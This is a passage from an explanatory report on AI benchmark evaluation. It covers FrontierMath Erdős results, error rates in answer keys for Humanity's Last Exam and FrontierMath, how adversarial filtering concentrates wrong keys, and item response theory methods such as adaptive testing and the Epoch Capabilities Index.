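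The answer key therefore can't be wrong, but the Lean version of a problem could still differ from what Erdős meant, and a model could then prove that version without solving the problem. Volunteers had already translated 50 of the 68 statements for an open-source project. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

The 68 items are also not all separate problems. Three come from one question, which is how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate statement for each number. A proof of any one would settle all three and add more than four percentage points to a model's score.

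Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with bigger budgets and various set-ups. It reports these separately, because they don't follow the benchmark's rules:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
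|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra can evidently solve the first two problems reliably. The other three solutions each cost more than $300, so the official 3% depends heavily on the spending limit. Money was not the only obstacle, since 63 of the 68 problems remained unsolved even after extra attempts brought the total cost to more than $220,000.

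A success on a test like this is much more informative than a failure. A verified proof shows that the model can do something no mathematician had managed, although Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to known methods. A failure might mean that the model had no good idea, or that it had one but couldn't finish translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane, the written proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

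Nobody knows in advance how hard these problems are. On GPQA, a model can be compared with experts' scores, but the only human result on these problems is that everyone who tried them has failed. A score of 3% therefore can't be read as a fraction of what a good mathematician can do.

Solutions will also enter training data once people publish them. Epoch AI says evaluators can then leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. That deals with memorisation, but it will leave only the problems that earlier models and mathematicians couldn't solve. As with Humanity's Last Exam, a low score will partly reflect that selection.

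## Wrong answer keys and their effect on scores

A benchmark marks a model's answer wrong whenever it differs from the answer key, even if the key is mistaken. Errors are common in the hardest benchmarks. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, and audits of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) have disputed about 15% to 30% of the answers they checked.

One reason is that few people can check such questions. A second contractor could solve a GSM8K problem in minutes, but a research-level question may take another specialist days, and the organisers may not find one. According to Phan and colleagues, HLE's reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Many answers therefore depended heavily on the person who wrote the question.

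### How filtering concentrates errors

Adversarial filtering, which keeps the questions a model fails, can increase the share of questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the filter model solves 60% of the 950 sound ones. The filter then removes 570 sound questions and keeps 380. If the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as a key, all 50 bad questions remain, and their share rises from 5% to about 12% (50 of 430).

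In general, if a share $e$ of submissions have wrong keys and the filter model solves a share $a$ of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-a)}.$$

With $e=5\%$ this gives:

| Sound questions the filter model solves | Wrong keys after filtering |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 60% | 12% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 98% | 72% |

Better filter models therefore produce a worse answer key, unless people check the surviving questions more carefully. Using several filter models has the same effect, because $a$ is then the share of sound questions that at least one of them solves.

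About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts for HLE, or roughly 19%, got past the models. If 5% of the attempts had wrong keys and all of those got through, about 27% of the questions that reached human reviewers had wrong keys. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true starting rate and some attempts were new versions of the same question. Reviewers then rejected most of the 13,000, so the final share also depends on how well they spotted errors.

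Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used human relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to measure how often the original labels were wrong. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all images, 28% of the images that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of this last group were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what the maker of a hard benchmark would want.

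These figures also show that the formula's assumption is too strict for images. They imply that at least one of the 66 classifiers agreed with the wrong label on about four-fifths of the mislabelled images. Mislabelled images still made up most of the images whose labels no classifier agreed with, because fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images were in that group.

Human review after the filtering can remove many of the mislabeled images. For ImageNet-A, another set of images that a classifier got wrong, annotators picked out clear pictures of a single object from the filtered images. Guo had someone label a sample of these pictures without seeing the original labels, and about 10% of the original labels turned out to be wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

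There is less direct evidence for text. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave medical questions to twelve language models and found 107 that all of them missed. One of these questions refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. Another is about the order of steps in an emergency. Every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the answer key has checking the pulse as the correct choice. No clinician has checked the 107 questions, so some may simply be hard.

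### How wrong keys cap scores and reorder models

Suppose a share $w$ of a finished benchmark's keys are wrong. If a model solves a share $t$ of the sound questions and matches a share $m$ of the wrong keys, its score is

$$s=(1-w)\,t+w\,m.$$

If a fraction $w$ of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores $1-w$ because it never matches a wrong key. With 15% wrong keys, a perfect model scores 85%, and a ten-point improvement on the correctly keyed questions raises the score by only 8.5 points. At that error rate, Claude Fable 5's 55.5% on HLE would correspond to getting about 65% of the correctly keyed questions right, if it matched none of the wrong keys.

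If every model misses all the wrong keys, and these are spread evenly across subjects, scores fall but the ranking stays the same. The order can change when models differ in how often they match wrong keys. For example, with 1,000 questions and 200 wrong keys:

| | Sound questions solved | Wrong keys matched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 480 of 800 (60%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 48.2% |
| Model B | 456 of 800 (57%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 49.6% |

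Model B knows less but ranks higher. It might match wrong keys because it saw them in training, shares the question writers' misconceptions, or makes lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Wrong keys concentrated in one subject can also change the ranking by hiding the advantage of a model that is good at that subject.

Wrong answer keys can change how models rank. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites earlier research in which label errors could lead people to choose the weaker of two models. When Guo rescored models on part of ImageNet-Hard, an image benchmark built by filtering, the best model's accuracy changed by only about one point, but some models in the top ten moved by up to two places.

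### The dispute over HLE's chemistry and biology

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, an AI agent called Crow searched the literature for evidence about each official answer, and independent experts also took part. FutureHouse concluded that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

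HLE's organisers had audited the questions themselves before release. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve 200 randomly sampled questions in full, removed or revised questions with the kinds of fault the students found, and repeated the process with another 200. Organisers, question writers and auditors discussed each reported error until they agreed. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports the resulting estimate of expert disagreement, 15.4% for the public set. The sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about five points either way.

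The organisers also reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions in response to FutureHouse's audit. Several experts considered each question, and the disagreement rate was about 18%. It rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. The organisers say that sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper showing that the key was right.

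They give two other reasons why outsiders may wrongly reject an answer. Some questions draw on the question writer's own laboratory experience, which a literature search can't confirm. Other questions are multiple-choice and ask for the most plausible of the given options, while outside reviewers looked for an answer that would be right even without the options.

The case for using several reviewers is convincing. The argument about laboratory experience is weaker, because FutureHouse's 30% counts answers that papers contradict, not answers they don't mention. Other experts also can't tell whether a model that disagrees with a key is wrong if the key is based on one person's unpublished observations. The point about multiple choice can explain only some of the disputes, since about three quarters of HLE's questions need an exact answer.

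Even the organisers' own figure is large enough to lower HLE's ceiling noticeably. The problem also extends beyond biology and chemistry. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found incorrect or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions.

### How HLE-Verified checked and repaired the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a two-stage procedure to try to check all 2,500 public questions and repair the faulty ones. They divided each question into the problem, the final answer, and the rationale, which is the writer's explanation of the answer.

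1. Outside experts judged whether each part was valid. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and a program compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then looked at both kinds of evidence and accepted a question only if they had positive reasons to think that the problem and answer were sound.
2. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, correcting the problem first, then the solution, then the answer. Models proposed further repairs. Internal experts chose or combined the proposals, keeping changes small and preserving what the question was meant to test.

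The experts confirmed 668 questions (27%) without changes and revised 1,143 (46%). They left 689 (28%) as uncertain, often because they lacked the specialist knowledge to decide.

"Revised" doesn't mean that the key was wrong. Many revisions fixed only the rationale, which doesn't affect scores. Zhai and colleagues sort the errors into 19 kinds:

| Part | Kinds of error | Examples of the kinds |
|---|---|---|
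| Problem | 5 | Ambiguity, missing information, false premises, faulty notation |
| Answer | 4 | Incorrect, incomplete, too vague to check, faulty notation |
| Rationale | 10 | Circular reasoning, missing assumptions, contradictory steps |

Plainly incorrect answers made up most of the answer errors in every subject analysed, from 71% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. Faults in the problems themselves varied more between subjects. In computer science, nearly all were notation or formatting errors. One chemistry problem gave molecular masses that made its equations impossible to satisfy.

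Some corrections are easy to confirm. In one mathematics question, the key was a formula that depends on a whole number $n$, and working out the answer for small $n$ showed that the formula was wrong.

Others are more debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A fast draft model proposes a token $t$, and the slower target model accepts it with probability

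$$\min\left(1,\frac{P_{\text{target}}(t)}{P_{\text{draft}}(t)}\right).$$

The question is what acceptance rate to expect if the same model is used in both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The original key was "less than 1" because graphics chips use different routines for the two roles, and rounding makes the probabilities differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed the key to exactly 1, arguing that this difference is a property of the hardware, not of the algorithm.

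The new key is mathematically correct. But the question writer apparently knew the theory and wanted to test whether models also knew what happens on real machines. Zhai and colleagues could have clarified the question by specifying real hardware and kept the original answer. Instead, they changed the key, which turned a test of practical knowledge into a test of a simple formula, even though their rules required them to preserve the question's purpose.

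### What happened to the scores

Zhai and colleagues ran eight models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, and report average gains of 7 to 10 points. Their detailed results cover seven of the models. The last two columns include only questions whose problem or answer they changed:

| Model | HLE | HLE-Verified | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
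| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The repairs broke a tie but otherwise left the models' ranking on the full set the same. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

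The table also gives a rough estimate of how many questions had faults that affect scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall, so the changed questions must be about 26% of the set. Most of the other models give nearly the same figure. The 26% is well above the organisers' 15.4%, but it also includes questions whose problem was unclear but whose key was correct.

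If 26% is right, GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the unchanged questions and 52% on the repaired ones, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 24% and 43%. The repaired questions seem to be easier, as the filtering argument predicts. A sound question got into HLE only if it was hard, but an easy question could get in if its key was wrong, and models could score well on it once the key was corrected. Wrong keys may still be lowering scores on the unchanged questions, because some of them are among the 689 uncertain ones.

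Wrong keys also explain part of the overconfidence that models show on HLE. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63 to 28. On many of these questions, it had confidently given the right answer, but the key was wrong.

### FrontierMath's error rate goes from 5% to 42%

For FrontierMath's launch in November 2024, its makers had a random subsample of problems reviewed a second time, and Besiroglu and colleagues reported that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It thought most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

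Version 2 followed on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's changelog:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

FrontierMath's rules don't require that models fail its problems, so filtering probably isn't the main cause of the errors. Difficulty alone seems enough to produce this many.

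The early estimate may have been so low because a second reviewer reading a long, plausible solution can easily miss the same mistake as the first. Models couldn't help at the time because they solved almost none of the problems. By 2026 the best models could solve most of them, so reviewers could compare the key with an independent answer and look closely wherever the two differed. The figures also aren't fully comparable, because the 2024 sample came from an earlier, smaller version and the 42% includes errors that weren't fatal.

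Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The formula for $s$ predicts this when models rarely match wrong keys, which is likely when the answers are numbers that are almost impossible to guess.

These errors may partly explain the 70% limit that Epoch AI guessed for 2025 models. If fatal errors affected a third of the problems, a perfect model would have scored only about 67%.

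### Whether models should help find the errors

Reviewers who use models to look for errors usually start with questions on which strong models disagree with the key. This finds errors efficiently. In Guo's data, the images that all 66 classifiers missed contained about as many wrong labels as an equal number of images picked by a method for finding label errors. But nearly every correction then moves the key towards an answer that some model gave. If a model and the key make the same mistake, reviewers don't look at the question, and the model keeps a point it doesn't deserve.

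This favours models in general, and especially those whose answers reviewers see. For example, Epoch AI found faults in two problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro (*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). After the corrections, GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 each gained credit for two problems, and two other settings of GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-5 Pro each gained credit for one. With 48 private problems, each is worth about two percentage points. The corrections were presumably right, but Epoch AI could have missed a fault that only another company's model would have exposed.

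Zhai and colleagues were aware of the risk, so they didn't treat agreement among models as proof that an answer was correct, and they left the final decisions to experts. But their published prompts show that models also drafted new answers, chose between competing repairs and audited the results. Experts may be inclined to accept a fluent solution written by a model.

Zhai and colleagues also work at Alibaba, many of them in the team that develops the Qwen models, two of which were tested. The results show no obvious favouritism, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points on the full set and four of the other six models gained more. But this can't rule out a bias that helps all strong models equally. Zhai and colleagues describe the models that helped with the checking only as "multiple frontier" solvers, so outsiders can't check whether those models gained more than the rest.

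Models also miss many errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several automatic warning signs on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which experts had identified as flawed. The signs were much better at finding flawed questions than random selection, but each caught only two to four of the nine. On ImageNet-A, Guo's two AI judges put the share of wrong labels at 4%, while the human annotator put it at 10%.

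A fairer check would have experts solve a random sample of questions, including ones where the models and the key agree, without seeing the key or any model's answer. This would show how often the models and the key are both wrong. It would also be expensive, for the same reason that the keys contain errors.

### What a repaired benchmark inherits

A corrected key makes a score more accurate without changing much else about the test. HLE-Verified has the same writers, emphasis on mathematics and short answers as HLE, and its questions are still ones that models from 2024 failed or appeared to fail. High scores on both versions aren't independent evidence that a model can reason, because most of the questions are identical.

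The original questions have also been public since early 2025. A model that memorised the old answers loses points wherever Zhai and colleagues changed the key, but it keeps its advantage on the questions they confirmed.

Errors can also spread from an original benchmark to others that reuse its questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found mistakes from GSM8K and from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in later benchmarks built on them. Sometimes a single mistake appeared in many generated variants of a question because the makers of the later benchmark assumed the original answer was correct. Several benchmarks can then penalise a model for the same correct answer, and their agreement makes the low scores look more trustworthy than they are.

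## Estimating an ability from right and wrong answers

Even with a perfect answer key, task accuracy counts an easy question as much as one that almost no model can answer, and scoring 70% on a hard benchmark may take more ability than scoring 90% on an easy one. Educational testers have long dealt with this by using item response theory, a family of statistical formulas that estimate the abilities of test-takers and the properties of the questions together. Evaluators now apply it to AI, treating models as the test-takers.

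### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

The simplest version gives each model one number, its ability $\theta$ (theta), and each item one number, its difficulty $b$. The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

This chance follows an S-shaped curve as ability increases. It stays near 0 for weak models, then rises and flattens out near 1 for strong ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model one unit above that difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model three units below it has a 5% chance.

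Some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do. The two-parameter formula allows for this with a discrimination $a$, which makes the curve steeper or flatter:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Suppose a model's ability grows from half a unit below an item's difficulty to half a unit above it. If $a=2$, its chance of answering correctly rises from 27% to 73%. If $a=0.5$, the chance rises only from 44% to 56%, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of ability.

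The three-parameter formula adds a floor $c$ for lucky guesses:

$$P=c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

On a question with four options, $c$ might be about 0.25, and the curve levels off there for weak models instead of falling to 0. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also adds a ceiling below 1 for items that even the best models often miss, for example because the answer key is wrong.

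### Two models with the same accuracy

Models A and B take the same three items. Both get two right, so both have an accuracy of 67%:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination $a$ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Difficulty $b$ | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model A | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Model B | Wrong | Right | Right |

The two-parameter formula gives A an ability of about 1.2 and B an ability of about −0.9, even though B solved the hardest item.

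A model's estimate is the $\theta$ that makes its actual answers most probable. For model A, this is the value that maximises $P_1\times P_2\times(1-P_3)$. Calculus turns the problem into a simpler condition. If $u_j$ is 1 for a right answer to item $j$ and 0 for a wrong one, the best $\theta$ satisfies

$$\sum_j a_ju_j=\sum_j a_jP_j(\theta).$$

The left side is a weighted total of the right answers, with discriminations as the weights. Model A's total is 2 + 1 = 3, and model B's is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The right side is the weighted total to expect from a model of ability $\theta$, which grows with $\theta$. A higher weighted total therefore always gives a higher estimate. Putting the two estimates into the formula confirms that the totals match:

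| Ability | Chance on item 1 | Chance on item 2 | Chance on item 3 | Expected weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | 98.7% | 76.5% | 52.2% | 3.0 |
| −0.92 | 54.0% | 28.5% | 27.7% | 1.5 |

B's mistake on item 1 lowers its estimate so much because a model with A's ability would make that mistake only about once in 77 attempts. Its success on item 3 raises the estimate only a little, since a model of ability −0.92 would get that item right 28% of the time anyway. If the discriminations were swapped, with 0.5 for the easy item and 2 for the hard one, B's estimate would be higher than A's, at about 1.9 against 0.5.

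If all the discriminations are equal, the left side is the number of right answers. Difficulty appears only on the right side, which is the same for everyone who takes the same items. With $a=1$ for every item, A and B both get an estimate of about 0.8. So adjusting for difficulty can't change how models rank if they all take the same items and the discriminations are equal.

Difficulty matters when models take different items. Suppose two models each get two out of three items right, but the first model's items have difficulties −2, −1 and 0, and the second model's have difficulties 0, 1 and 2. With $a=1$, their ability estimates are about −0.2 and 1.8.

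Three answers are far too few to compare A and B reliably. The standard errors of their original estimates are about 1.9 and 0.9, so the gap of 2.1 between the estimates could easily be due to chance. A model that gets all three right has no finite estimate, because a higher $\theta$ always makes a perfect score more probable. Evaluators usually prevent this by adding a prior, an assumption that extreme abilities are unlikely, which pulls estimates towards the middle.

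### Fitting abilities and items together

In practice, nobody knows the items' parameters in advance. Evaluators start with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell, and they estimate everything from that. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, do it by alternation:

1. Start with rough values for all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations.
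2. Hold the items' values fixed and find the abilities that fit the answers best.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and find the best difficulty and discrimination for each item.
4. Put the numbers back on a standard scale, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until they stop changing.

This can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours without being the best overall.

Step 4 is necessary because the scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the formula fits equally well. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the discriminations also leaves the fit unchanged. Evaluators therefore have to choose a zero and a unit, for instance by setting the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Because the zero is arbitrary, as it is in degrees Celsius, an ability of 2 isn't twice an ability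 of 1.

Multiplying probabilities, as in the worked example, also requires local independence, which means that among models of equal ability, getting one item right does not change the chance of getting another right. The three statements about colouring the plane in FrontierMath Erdős violate this condition, since a proof of any one settles the other two. Questions about a shared passage can violate it too, if misreading the passage makes every answer wrong. The formula then counts one success or failure several times, and the estimate looks more precise than it is.

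### Choosing questions to suit the model

Once evaluators have the items' parameters, they can give each model the questions that reveal most about it. Educational testers call this adaptive testing. A very easy question is a waste of time for a strong model, because everyone already knows it will answer correctly. Under the two-parameter formula, the usual measure of an item's usefulness is its Fisher information,

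$$I=a^2P(1-P),$$

which is greatest when the model has a 50% chance. For the three items in the example, it works out as follows:

| Current ability estimate | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 4 | Under 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

An adaptive test would give item 1 to a weak model, item 2 to a stronger one, and item 3 only to a very strong one. After each answer, it would update the ability estimate and pick the most informative remaining item.

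Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, built such a test for language models. They fitted the two-parameter formula separately to six benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, using the answers of 102 models. They then tried the method on six other models by testing between 61 and 94 saved versions of each from different points in its training. To see whether an estimate held up elsewhere, they compared each version's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another benchmark meant to test the same capability. They also measured how much the estimates jumped about from one saved version to the next. Lower is better in both halves of the table:

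| | 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error in rank** | | | |
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive items, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| **Fluctuation during training** | | | |
| Random items, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, estimated ability | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

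Most of the improvement in rank comes from replacing accuracy with estimated ability, while choosing items adaptively mainly makes the estimates steadier. The gain in rank is large for very short tests, but with 500 items it shrinks to less than one place. Earlier critics had objected that item response theory makes results fluctuate more, and Hofmann and colleagues found this to be true of two older methods that give every model the same shortened test. One of them, tinyBenchmarks, scored 30.5 for fluctuation with 100 items, which was worse than a random selection of 100.

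An adaptive test can also stop once its estimate is precise enough. For one model on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense questions, the test needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

The method also avoids most wrong answer keys. Random samples of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 questions with known labelling errors, compared with 0.01 in adaptively chosen sets of the same size. Strong models don't do much better than weak ones on a question with a wrong key, so the question gets a low discrimination and the test rarely picks it. But a sound question can also have a low discrimination if it tests something different from the rest. In a benchmark made up mostly of mathematics, a question about hummingbird anatomy might look like an error. An adaptive test could therefore drop part of what the benchmark's makers wanted to measure.

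Hofmann and colleagues also point out that the formula gives the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the 102 models solved. A model that is better than all 102 will quickly reach these items, and the test has no information about which of them are harder. The parameters therefore need regular updates with answers from newer models.

### Predicting many benchmarks from a few answers

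In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive testing to many benchmarks at once. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In each of 20 trials, they used 55 of the models to estimate the items' parameters. They then gave adaptively chosen items to the other ten models and predicted their accuracy on tasks they hadn't taken. The predictions for 112 such tasks were off by an average of less than 7 percentage points after 16 items and less than 6 points after 128.

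They also took into account that some questions use many more tokens than others. With GPT-4o, an average question from a task about faulty data tables uses 60 times as many tokens as one about world religions. Dividing each question's usefulness by the number of tokens it was expected to use cut the tokens needed to reach the 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing questions only for their low token use didn't work.

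The 112 tasks were new only to the ten models, because the formula had already used the other 55 models' answers to them. A new benchmark has no such answers, so evaluators would first have to run it in full on a good number of models. An average error of 6 or 7 points is also too large to rank leading models that score within a point or two of each other. The method is more useful for roughly estimating, at low cost, what a new model can do. Krumdick and colleagues left models that reason at length out of their main analysis, although a preliminary check suggested that the results also apply to those models.

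### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks saturate so quickly that an old model and a new one often have no useful test in common. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, and the best recent models would all do nearly perfectly on tests from GPT-2's time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by treating each whole benchmark as if it were a single item. If model $m$ has capability $C_m$, and benchmark $b$ has difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$, its expected score is

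$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible combinations were missing. Models that have taken several benchmarks provide the links. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and neither has taken the other test. A third model has taken both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, then:

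- The old model's capability is 0, because it scores 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 0.
- The third model's capability is 2, because a gap of 2 gives 88%.
- The hard benchmark's difficulty is 4, because a model 2 units below it gets 12%.
- The new model's capability is 4, because it scores 50% on that benchmark.

The estimated distance between the old and new models depends entirely on the model in the middle. If that model's training data had included some of the easy benchmark's questions and it had scored 95%, the new model's estimate would rise from 4 to nearly 5, even though the new model hadn't changed. Using many linking models reduces this risk, unless they all have the same weakness.

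Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of its ability. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists a score of about 142 for one version of GPT-5 mini, which got 78% on a set of mock math competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath.

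Benchmarks with the same difficulty can have considerably different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4. But a model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well near that level but is much less useful further away.

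The formula predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks that many models have taken, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on those with more than 40 scores. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. A single number leaves out such differences, so *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model.

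Ho and colleagues list several other weaknesses. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its influence, even though the models answer no new questions. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have yet done well on them. The collection also leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the index, warns that older models' scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch AI adds models and benchmarks and fits everything again.

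Indices built with the same formula aren't necessarily comparable either. Anthropic has adapted the Epoch AI index for its own use, adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Too few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones to compare Anthropic's scores directly with Epoch AI's published scores.

The lack of a natural unit is a problem when people use the index to measure the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability grew by about 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by about 0.69 units a year afterwards. Changing the zero or the size of the unit wouldn't affect that near-doubling, but stretching one end of the scale would. They also relate capability to the time people need for the longest tasks a model can usually complete. On their overall trend of 0.55 units a year, this time grows about 7.6-fold annually, so steady progress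 on one scale is exponential on the other. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the charts of these two measures are essentially the same picture and that neither axis really measures capability. Progress did accelerate on the index's scale, but an equally reasonable scale might show a larger acceleration or none.

### A weighted average instead

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines benchmarks more simply. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category counting for 25%. On the version launched in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57.

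People choose these weights, and a one-point lead can depend on the choice. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, counts for 15% of the index, and CritPt v2, a physics test, counts for 10%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on the coding test and 61% on the physics test, while GPT-6 Astra scored 42% and 72%. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the coding test to the physics test would add 1.5 points to Claude Opus 5.5's total and 3 points to GPT-6 Astra's, which would probably put GPT-6 Astra first.

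Some of the weighting is less visible because it comes from how scores are rescaled. One of the nine evaluations, AA-Briefcase, produces a chess-style rating from head-to-head comparisons instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 0.656. Dividing by 1,000 would have doubled the effect of any rating difference on the combined score.

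Averages also stop being comparable over time when the tests change. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on its Intelligence Index in August, five points higher than the best model scored on the October version. The October version was harder, so the lower score doesn't mean that the best models got worse. To track progress, the company launched a separate Progress Index in October, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate across its evaluations. Globaia had used the Intelligence Index for its chart, but switched to Epoch AI's index in November because Artificial Analysis had rescored only the newest models on the new version.

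Item response theory also weights benchmarks, but it estimates the weights from the data. A benchmark gets more weight if its scores rise sharply with the ability that the other benchmarks also seem to reflect. This avoids arguments about percentages, but the result isn't neutral, because somebody still has to decide which benchmarks to include. The method can also give little weight to a skill that people care about if scores on it don't correlate with the rest. The estimated scale is better for comparing models from different years, but someone choosing a model for office work may be better served by an average whose weights they can read and change.

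### Few models, and many of them related

A large school exam may have many thousands of test-takers, but evaluators often have only tens or hundreds of models, so their estimates of the items' parameters are much less certain. Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how consistent it is but does not add another test-taker.

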